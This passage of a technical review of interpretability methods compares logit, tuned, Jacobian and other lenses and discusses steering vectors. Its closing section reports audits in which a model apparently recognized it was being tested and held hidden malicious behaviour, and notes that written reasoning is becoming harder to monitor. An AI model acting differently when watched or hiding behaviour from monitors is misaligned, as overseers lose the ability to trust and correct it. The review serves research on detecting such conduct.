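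The model can do without $z_L$ at any single step, however, presumably because the next updates rebuild it from $z_H$ and the puzzle. It also doesn't need $z_L$ to keep changing. Freezing $z_L$ at its value from an early step made almost no difference, while freezing $z_H$ near the start caused a 9.1-point drop. $f_H$ may just need a plausible $z_L$, in which case some of the 19.3-point drop from setting $z_L$ to zero comes from zero being an unusual input. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing.

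Swapping $z_H$ confirms that it holds the solution. Replacing it with another puzzle's $z_H$ moved the output towards that puzzle's solution and overwrote some of the original clues. After a swap at the last step, only 11.6% of cells were correct, about the one in nine that two unrelated Sudoku solutions share by chance. A swap at step 4 did nearly as much damage, although the model still had the original puzzle as input and many steps left to recover.

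On mazes, zeroing $z_H$ did more damage than zeroing $z_L$, but swapping in states from another maze gave a different result. Swapping $z_L$ lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onward, while swapping $z_H$ had little effect until the last step. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that $z_L$ carries the route between steps and that $z_H$ matters mainly for the final output.

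The swaps show that $z_L$ contains information about the particular maze and that the model uses it, since otherwise another maze's state could not cause errors. The route may also exist elsewhere. When $z_L$ is zero, the model can apparently recover most of the necessary information from $z_H$ and the maze, but a wrong $z_L$ supplies a route that contradicts both.

The names "answer" and "scratchpad" therefore suit HRM better on Sudoku than on mazes, even though the output head uses $z_H$ in both. The tasks also differ in how much revision they need. On mazes, the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% to 88.7% after one further step and then levelled off near 93%, so most of the improvement happens by step 4. Rodrigues and Kang tested one trained model per task and did not test the Tiny Recursive Model, whose two states may have different roles.

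Even the readable state gives little indication of how close the model is to solving a puzzle. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error falls smoothly over the steps only when averaged over many Sudokus. On a single puzzle, the error typically stays level for many steps and then drops suddenly to zero. When the grid is wrong halfway through, the model may be one step from the solution or may never reach it.

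### Function vectors

Language models can often infer a task from examples. After "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, France:", a model will usually continue with "Paris". A function vector is a vector that has a similar effect to the examples when a researcher adds it to the residual stream. The simplest way to make one is to run the same questions with and without examples and subtract the average streams at the last token:

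$$v_\ell = \overline{h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}} - \overline{h_\ell^{\text{without}}}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell .$$

The first equation gives the vector at layer $\ell$. The second adds the vector, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the stream for a new question without examples.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made such vectors for 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, translation into Spanish and giving a word's first letter. Nadaf used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and expected to find cases where the logit lens could read the answer but the vector failed to produce it.

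A task counted as readable if, at some layer, the lens placed the correct token among its top ten for more than 10% of questions. It counted as steerable if the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, 10 were steerable but not readable, 3 were readable but not steerable, and 1 was neither.

The table lists those ten, in percent. "Unsteered" is the model's accuracy without examples or a vector, and "steered" is its accuracy with the vector, for the best of eight ways of wording the question. The last two columns are from a follow-up test described below.

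| Model | Task | Unsteered | Logit lens | Steered | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | capitals | 8 | 5.6 | 88 | 39.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama base | categories | 4 | 2.3 | 40 | 44.1 | 18.4 |
| Llama instruct | first letter | 27 | 4.7 | 96 | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma instruct | first letter | 41 | 8.1 | 100 | 91.2 | 34.6 |
| Mistral instruct | capitals | 2 | 5.6 | 54 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
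| Llama base | first letter | 17 | 0 | 46 | 33.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama base | object colours | 3 | 2.4 | 48 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| Gemma instruct | object colours | 6 | 5.9 | 90 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| Mistral instruct | object colours | 2 | 7.1 | 88 | 88.2 | 98.5 |
| Mistral instruct | synonyms | 9 | 9.1 | 44 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Using the best wording makes the contrast look larger. Averaged over all eight wordings, steering gave 66.5% for capitals in Llama base, compared with 88% for the best wording. For categories, the average was 8.5%, which is below the threshold.

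More importantly, the lens readings come from the unsteered runs. In most of these cases, the model rarely answered correctly without steering, so there was little for the lens to detect. Llama base presumably stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but it does not reliably treat the prompt as a request for a capital until the vector is added. The low readings therefore do not show that the steered model reaches the answer through a state the lens cannot read.

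The scoring also differs between the two measures. The lens output counts as correct only if the right token comes next, whereas a generated answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first few tokens. Without steering, Gemma instruct named the first letter correctly 41% of the time, while the lens gave it in at most 8.1% of cases. The scoring probably explains most of this gap, because at the final layer the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction.

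Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. The lens's success rate rose to 91.8% for object colours in Mistral instruct, but never exceeded 7.8% for capitals in Llama base. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into the stream in Mistral and redirect later layers in Llama and Gemma. But the steered Llama model must produce the capital at some point, so the low reading may again mean that the capital is often not the next token.

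### What the vector itself contains

Nadaf also put the function vectors themselves through the output head. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task.

This is expected because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't favour either. It adds something closer to an instruction to name the capital, and the vocabulary has no token for that. The heads in GPT-2 Small that use position to signal which name to avoid have the same problem. The first-letter vector in Llama base is a partial exception, since most of its top tokens were single characters, though not the correct letters.

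The layer numbers fit this explanation. In Llama instruct, vectors for capitals worked best around layer 5, but capitals first became readable through the lens at layer 30, which leaves many layers in between to carry out the instruction. In the terms used for single components, the vector has a small direct effect on the answer and a large total effect.

### Looking for the answer with a stronger decoder

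The unsteered stream may already have contained the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. A simplified tuned lens, which corrects for drift, hardly helped. Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer to predict the answer from the stream, and tested it on held-out questions. Nadaf also trained a control probe on the same data with the answers shuffled. The main probe counted as successful if it had the correct token in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least five points.

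It recovered five of the ten cases, the first five in the table. The clearest is the first letter in Gemma instruct, at 91.2% against 34.6%. The model had evidently computed the letter by layer 38 of 42, but in a form that the output head could not use. The results for capitals are less certain because they cover only 18 countries.

Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried and calls them the strongest evidence that steering doesn't need a readable answer. For most of the five, though, the test could hardly have detected a readable answer. The correct answers include only about eight colours, so a probe that always lists the common colours will nearly always have the right one in its top ten. The control did this and scored 88% or more, which left the real probe little room to beat it.

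The probe also has trouble when each question has its own answer, because it must then predict tokens that were never answers in its training data. In Gemma base, the plain logit lens found 93.3% of capitals and the probe found none. The probe's failure on synonyms in Mistral may have the same cause. The only remaining unrecovered case where the test had much chance of finding something is the first letter in Llama base, where the probe beat the control by two points.

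### Does readability predict steering?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the logit lens is a good guide to whether steering will work. Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct token first, then built vectors that pushed the model towards a particular answer. The vector for "Spanish", for example, is the average residual stream on questions whose answer is "Spanish" minus the average on questions with other answers. Billa measured success by how much the vector raised that token's probability on those other questions.

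In five models, across 24 sets of two-answer questions, the best lens reading had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. The lens also helped choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a steering vector for "Paris" at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The vector had no effect at the middle layer, where nothing could be read through the lens.

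Billa's explanation is that the output head is roughly linear, so adding a vector to the stream adds the vector's own token scores to the output. This works if the vector's scores favour the intended word. The explanation also assumes that the remaining layers change little, which is more reasonable at layer 22 of 26 than at layer 5 of 32.

Question sets with readings near zero also had steering effects near zero, which raises the overall correlations. Among sets with readings above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in three other models. On question sets that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. For odd and even numbers, the lens was right 27% of the time, but steering towards "odd" did almost nothing because the vector's own scores ranked that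 word 13,440th.

Much of the disagreement between Billa and Nadaf arises because Billa's vectors contain an answer, while Nadaf's contain a task that later layers use to compute the answer. For Billa's vectors, it therefore matters a great deal whether the output head can decode the answer at the layer where the vector is inserted. Billa's results also help explain Nadaf's low readings. The lens was right at most 17% of the time on questions that Gemma-2-2B got wrong, and Nadaf's ten cases come mostly from questions that the models got wrong without help.

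Nadaf's data also agree with Billa's more than the title suggests. Readability and steerability went together in 59 of the 72 combinations. The rank correlation between the lens readings and the best steering scores is positive in all six models, from about 0.3 in Gemma base to 0.85 in Llama base, if we exclude the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, which Nadaf scored differently. Nadaf's claim that steering always does at least as well as the lens has exceptions. In Mistral base, for example, the lens found every Spanish translation and steering produced 92% of them.

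Billa advises that steering with a difference of averages will have a negligible effect if the best lens reading is below 5%, and will fail if the information is present only in a nonlinear form. The first-letter vector in Llama instruct is a counterexample to both claims. Its lens reading was 4.7% even with ten guesses allowed, and the nonlinear probe did much better, yet steering reached 96%. A low reading is good reason to doubt a vector meant to promote one word near the end of a model, but not a vector that sets the model's task.

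## Replacing the layers that a direct readout skips

In Nadaf's experiments, the logit lens could not read a word's first letter from a late state in Gemma, but a trained nonlinear probe could. The logit lens skips the several layers that the model would still run on such a state. Newer methods replace these layers with a substitute, which ranges from a single matrix to a modified run of the layers themselves. This makes more states readable, but it makes it harder to tell whether a word was in the state or came from the substitute.

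### Drift and bias

Skipping layers would do less harm if every layer encoded information in the same way. Belrose and colleagues measured representational drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of each layer's hidden states, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate these matrices. With those two removed, neighbouring layers had similar matrices, and the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it, which is a problem for a direct readout because the output head is trained on the last layer's states.

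How much this matters depends on the model. On one sample text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

The logit lens also favours certain tokens regardless of the text. If an early state merely lacked information, the lens should be uncertain about each prompt but still give each token about the right probability on average. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the average of the final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the averaged final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A word near the top of a logit lens list may therefore be one the lens would rank highly for almost any input.

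### A trained map for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for both problems by transforming the state before it reaches the output head:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ replaces the zero that the logit lens assigns to the later layers' additions, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the state to the final layer's coordinates. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, minimizing the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. This took 250 steps on about 66 million tokens.

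The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. The more the two layers' covariances differed, the worse it worked (rank correlation −0.78), which is good evidence that drift was the problem.

Belrose and colleagues argue that training does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has, because the training targets are the model's own predictions and not the correct answers. This is an advantage over ordinary probes, but the lens can still learn what the later layers usually do, so its readings may not describe layer $\ell$ alone.

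### Keeping the feed-forward blocks

Li and Janson applied optimal ablation, their method of replacing a component with a fitted constant, to the skipped layers in 2024. Their OCA (Optimal Constant Attention) lens fixes the output of every later attention block at the last token and lets the feed-forward blocks run. Starting from $v_\ell = h_\ell$, each later layer $k$ computes

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + a_k + \text{FFN}_k(v_{k-1} + a_k),$$

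leaving out the normalization inside the layer. The output head then decodes the final $v$. Fitting chooses the constants $a_k$ to keep the result close to the model's own prediction.

Since the attention outputs are constant, no further information about the input can arrive from other tokens, so anything specific to the prompt must have been in $h_\ell$. An OCA lens also has far fewer parameters to fit than a tuned lens. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, a tuned lens has about 2.6 million parameters per layer, while an OCA lens has at most 76,800.

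Despite this, the OCA lens predicted GPT-2 XL's output better than the tuned lens did. Its KL divergence from the model's prediction fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens never got that low, even at the last layer. The last token's state must therefore hold nearly all the context that the model will use by layer 35. After that, the feed-forward blocks do most of the remaining computation, which a single matrix can only approximate.

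A lens can predict the output well and still use the state differently from the model. To check for this, Li and Janson picked directions that matter to each lens, set the state's component along one of them to its average, and recorded how the predictions of the lens and the model changed. They compared the sizes of the changes and which tokens gained or lost probability. The OCA lens matched the model better on both measures at every layer. This is to be expected, since the OCA lens contains the model's own feed-forward blocks, but it answers the concern that those blocks might behave erratically once attention is fixed.

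When a prompt includes wrongly labelled examples, a model may classify the input correctly in a middle layer and then change its answer to match the examples. With such prompts on Wikipedia topics, the best layer of GPT-2 XL beat the final output by 19.2 percentage points when read with the tuned lens and by 28.8 with the OCA lens. The OCA lens had the larger gain on 11 of the 15 datasets.

### The Jacobian lens

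Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, were less interested in the next token. They wanted to know which words a state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the skipped layers with their average linear effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

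The derivative measures how a small change at position $t$ affects the final state at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts. A derivative from a single prompt would reflect both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and its particular use of that concept in that prompt. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency.

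In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, but it only counted to five. The lens's top words along the way included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the next token replaced these words.

Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens has vectors only for single-token concepts and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the derivatives at some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the states at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably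 than the original lens, though they present this work as preliminary.

### Running the later layers on one position

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) runs the model's own layers, including attention, but lets each position attend only to itself. The attention weight is therefore always 1, and each head just transforms that position's own vector. As with the OCA lens, no more information can arrive from the rest of the prompt, but iLens has no constants to fit and needs no training text.

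The last layers of a model tend to push the state towards the next token, which can hide an intermediate concept. iLens therefore weakens them:

$$u_k = v_{k-1} + w_k\,\text{Attn}^{\text{self}}_k(v_{k-1}), \qquad v_k = u_k + w_k\,\text{FFN}_k(u_k).$$

The weight $w_k$ is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls linearly to 0.01. If it were 0 everywhere, iLens would be the logit lens.

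*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar method, the Geometric Lens, which also removes attention between tokens. It makes the bolder claim that hidden states have a correct reading and that this lens finds it. The paper argues that a network with piecewise-linear layers divides its space of states into regions. If no further information arrives from other tokens, every state in a region leads to the same output token, which is the region's label.

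This definition is clear, but it is hard to accept as the ground truth about a state, because in a real run information arrives from other tokens and the model learned to encode its states on that basis. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own tests, the better setting also depended on the goal. Running the last layers at full strength was better for predicting the next token, while weakening them was better for recovering intermediate concepts. Both versions block attention between tokens, and neither is obviously correct.

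### One state, five readings

A small example shows how the substitutes differ. Suppose a state is (3, 1) and, ignoring normalization, its two numbers are the logits of tokens A and B. Two blocks remain, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block adds $(0, c)$, where $c$ depends on other tokens and is 4 in this run. The feed-forward block then subtracts 2 from the first number and adds 2 to the second for every unit by which the first number exceeds 2.

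| Readout | Attention adds | Feed-forward block adds | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) | 1 | 7 |
| Logit lens | nothing | nothing | 3 | 1 |
| OCA lens, with a fitted constant of (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| iLens at full strength | nothing | (−2, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| J-lens, current position only | nothing | (−3, 3) | 0 | 4 |

The iLens row assumes that the token's own vector adds nothing through attention. For the J-lens, the first number exceeds 2 in half of the texts used for averaging. The feed-forward block's average slope is then half its slope in this run, but the lens applies that average to the whole 3, not just the excess over 2.

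The logit lens scores A higher, and the other three score B higher. None of them gives B its full 7, because part of that came from other tokens after the state was read. A tuned lens might come closer, because its map can learn to add the 4 if states like (3, 1) are nearly always followed by $c=4$ in the training text. It would then be the best predictor of the output but the least reliable guide to what the state contained, since the 4 was not in the state.

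### How the lenses compare

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested iLens on concepts that a model should represent but need not output. In the text tasks, these include the correct spelling of a misspelled word and the hidden step in a two-step question, such as Mars in "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun". In the image tasks, the concept is an object's colour, shape or name, read at the positions that represent the object's part of the picture. The score, Pass@10, is how often the concept is among the lens's top ten tokens, averaged over the model's layers.

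Across 14 models that accept images, iLens scored 56.6% on the image tasks and the J-lens scored 31.2%. Across 18 language models, iLens scored 24.5% on the text tasks and the J-lens scored 16.8%. The table gives scores for some individual models. Patchscopes, an earlier method, copies the state into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there.

| Model and tasks | Logit lens | J-lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
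|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 21.1% | 13.3% | 25.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, images | 23.6% | 38.8% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, text | 16.2% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, text | 13.8% | 9.4% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 23.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, text | 16.3% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 28.2% |

The advantage is large for images and modest for text, and it varies by task. Patchscopes did about twice as well as iLens on arithmetic in Qwen3.5-9B, and the J-lens did better on two-step questions in OLMo-3-7B. Each task had only 50 examples.

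Some of the image scores may be easier to reach than they look. In the colour and shape tasks, the instruction before the image is to describe "the shape and color of the objects", and the computer-generated scenes use only eight colours. A lens that listed all eight at every position would always have the right one in its top ten, much like Nadaf's control probe. In Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens assigned the right colour an average probability of 9.1%, which is also what each colour would get if 73% were spread evenly over all eight. This objection is weaker for naming objects in photographs, which has many more possible answers. On that task, iLens scored 77.1% and the J-lens 24.4%.

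The J-lens scored lower than the plain logit lens in three of the table's six rows. An informal replication on GPT-2 had already found something similar. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. At early layers of GPT-2 Small, the token's median rank was in the thousands with the J-lens and no worse than 43 with the logit lens.

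This result is weak evidence about larger models. GPT-2 is among the models on which the logit lens works best, and the replication averaged over 30 texts, later 150, instead of 1,000. The J-lens is also not designed to find the next token, but it did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five positions ahead too, which is harder to explain by its design. Leaving out the first positions of each text when computing the average improved the J-lens's median rank in early layers by up to 20 times, though it remained far behind the logit lens. That fits Ayonrinde and Lindsey's later finding that a few bad positions can spoil the average.

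Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested whether a lens can guide changes to a state. They used the gradient of each lens's score to replace one concept with another, then let the unmodified model continue. On two-step questions in Qwen3.5-9B, edits based on iLens shifted the output towards the new concept by 47.1 points, compared with 26.1 for edits based on the J-lens. Because the unmodified model produces the output, this test gives better evidence than a readout does that the method finds directions the model uses.

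This comparison doesn't isolate the reason for the difference. For these edits, the iLens calculation continues to the end of the prompt, while the J-lens calculation stops at the edited token. iLens did worse when it also stopped there, so the longer path probably explains part of the difference.

### A recurrent model with its own decoder

Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, comes with a possible substitute already built in. It passes each input through two opening blocks, then repeatedly through the same four recurrent blocks, R1 to R4, and finally through two closing blocks called the coda. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, read its intermediate states $s_i$ both with the logit lens and through the coda:

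$$\text{CodaLens}(s_i) = \text{Norm}\big(C(\text{Norm}(s_i))\big)\,W_U,$$

where $C$ is the pair of coda blocks. They asked the model 100 arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", told it to answer immediately, and ran the recurrent blocks 16 times. The table shows the top five tokens for two of the states.

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
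| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The two lenses work at different points in the model. After R4, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens were numbers or minus signs, while almost none of the logit lens's were. After R1 and R2, the reverse was true. Someone using only the logit lens would have seen the numbers disappear and return 16 times in a single run.

It is expected that the coda works at R4, because in normal use it receives its input only from R4. It is more surprising that the logit lens works at R1, since training never applies the output head directly to those states. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 uses an unusual code because its output has to work as input to both the next round and the coda. They conclude that researchers must choose the lens separately for each layer.

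The choice also affects what one can conclude about the model's reasoning. If Huginn worked out (2 × 3) + 1 in steps, 6 should become readable before 7. Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern on 67 questions, using each lens only at the block where it worked best. The intermediate and final answers rose together in the early rounds, with the final answer usually ahead. This is some evidence against step-by-step reasoning, but the coda can also do arithmetic itself. Its blocks include normal attention, so they can draw on the question again as well as on the state at the last position.

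### When the substitute supplies the answer

A coda that does arithmetic raises the same problem as Flan-T5's decoder, which might have supplied "Bogotá" from a state that conveyed only "capital" and "Colombia". Any substitute that does more than change coordinates can add content that the state did not contain. A substitute that imitates the skipped layers more closely also does more of their computation.

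A trained lens may show the model's final answer instead of the intermediate concept that a layer represents. In the question about the fourth planet, the final answer is "red", so training pushes a tuned lens to decode any state that usually precedes "red" as "red". If a middle layer represents Mars, the lens may never show it. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) cites Gurnee and colleagues' observation that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" in this way. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests of intermediate concepts, the tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens, which is partly why Banayeeanzade and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

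A tuned lens can also rely on information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a state encodes only that the text is a French recipe, and a later attention block always copies the word "butter" from the ingredients. A tuned lens can learn to predict "butter" from the information that the text is a French recipe, so changing that information in the state would change the lens's prediction but not the model's. Li and Janson's test of causal faithfulness is designed to detect such cases.

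iLens and the OCA lens prevent the later layers from fetching anything, but not from computing. Their feed-forward blocks can still recall facts. If "Mars" appears when iLens starts from layer 10, the state at layer 10 may already represent Mars, or it may represent only "fourth planet from the Sun", with a feed-forward block at layer 15 producing the name. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that concepts become readable much earlier with iLens, on average at 30.6% of the model's depth for images, compared with 62.8% for the J-lens. This shows that the state at that depth is enough for the model's own layers to reach the concept. It does not show that the model has reached it by then.

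How serious this is depends on the question. A lens that computes is better for testing whether a state contains enough information to produce "Mars". A lens that computes as little as possible is better for finding where in the network the name first appears, although drift will hide some of the answer.

### Two languages for one state

Fitted lenses also depend on the text used to fit them. *Sparse Readout Prism* tested this by fitting one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applying both to the same states. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

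Researchers have used such readings to find out which language a model uses internally. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, read English words from a model's middle layers on a Chinese prompt and took this as evidence that the model was working in English. The table shows how often two lenses gave different top tokens on 80 prompts (90 for English and German). The range covers four layers.

| Model | Lenses compared | Different top token |
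|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese J-lens | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | two English J-lenses, fitted on different texts | 1–8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | two Chinese J-lenses, fitted on different texts | 2–10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese J-lens | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German J-lens | 29–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English J-lens and a trained linear map, also fitted on English | 49–92% |

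The comparisons within one language show that the disagreement between lenses is not just noise from using few texts. Each lens in the table used 100 texts, and tripling that number for Qwen3.5-9B barely changed how often the lenses disagreed. On 39 of the 80 Chinese–English prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. The language of the readout is therefore poor evidence about the language of the computation.

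The last row is just as problematic, because both lenses were fitted on English text and differed only in method. Even two versions of the same method can give different results. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained two kinds of tuned lens on GPT-2 Small, both with the same number of parameters. One used a full matrix and the other used a matrix split into two smaller factors. The lenses predicted the model's output equally well but gave the same top token only 79% of the time on average.

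*Sparse Readout Prism* offers a way to find what two such readings have in common. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the columns of the unembedding matrix, so that each token's column is approximately a sum of a few shared features $d_i$. If $\tilde h$ is the state that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the logit of token $w$ splits into

$$\tilde h\cdot u_w = \tilde h\cdot\mu + \sum_i z_{w,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i) + \text{error},$$

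where $\mu$ is the average column and $z_{w,i}$ is how much of feature $i$ the token's column contains. "London" and "伦敦" have different columns but share features. In the example above, the same feature contributed most to both words. Across all the Qwen prompts on which the English and Chinese lenses disagreed, this was true 44% of the time, and in Ministral about 60%.

The lenses therefore often give different words for the same concept, but far from always. The features also depend on how one trains the autoencoder. With different random seeds, a new dictionary recovered 72–75% of the tokens that two earlier ones had agreed on. The autoencoder can also approximate the unembedding matrix poorly. In a small Gemma 4 model, replacing the matrix with its reconstruction preserved the top token on only 33% of states.

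### Reading a single head or feature

Most of these methods are designed for a complete hidden state, so not all of them can be applied to the output of one head or one learned feature. The J-lens can, as can the similar Query Lens, because before normalization the J-lens only multiplies its input by a matrix, without adding a constant. Applying it to two components separately and adding the results therefore gives the same vector as applying it to their sum.

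The tuned lens includes a constant, $b_\ell$, that belongs to the whole state and not to any one component. One can leave it out and use only the matrix $A_\ell$, but training also fitted $A_\ell$ to complete states, which is the weakness Lee and colleagues pointed out.

iLens and the OCA lens are harder to adapt because their feed-forward blocks are nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron is active only to the extent that its input exceeds 1.5, and two heads each supply 1. Either head alone leaves the neuron silent, while together they activate it at 0.5. Separate readings would miss this completely. One could run the lens on the full state with and without a head and compare the results, but the difference would then depend on what the other head supplied. Li and Janson mention decoding other activations as future work.

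Pettyjohn and colleagues instead train a separate lens for each place in the model. Their OmniLens learns a small correction to the logit lens,

$$A = I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,BC,$$

where $I$ leaves the vector unchanged, $B$ and $C$ are narrow matrices with only $r$ columns and rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. This keeps the number of parameters low enough to fit 482 lenses to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including lenses for the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. An earlier method, Attention Lens, does the same for single heads.

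A lens trained on one component's output is fitted to match the model's final prediction, so it can learn to fill in what the other components usually add. It shows how much of the final prediction can be guessed from that component, which may be much more than the component contributes. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the places where a behaviour was easiest to read were not always the best places to change it.

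### Use in monitoring

Uncertainty about what a lens adds matters more when people rely on it to catch misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to audit models and found words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being tested, which suggested that it had recognized the test. Removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. *Sparse Readout Prism* proposes checking how far such findings depend on the text used to fit the lens, for example by varying how often that text discusses oversight.

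Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants monitors that inspect a model's internal states. Its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its written reasoning may catch less than it used to. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal states.
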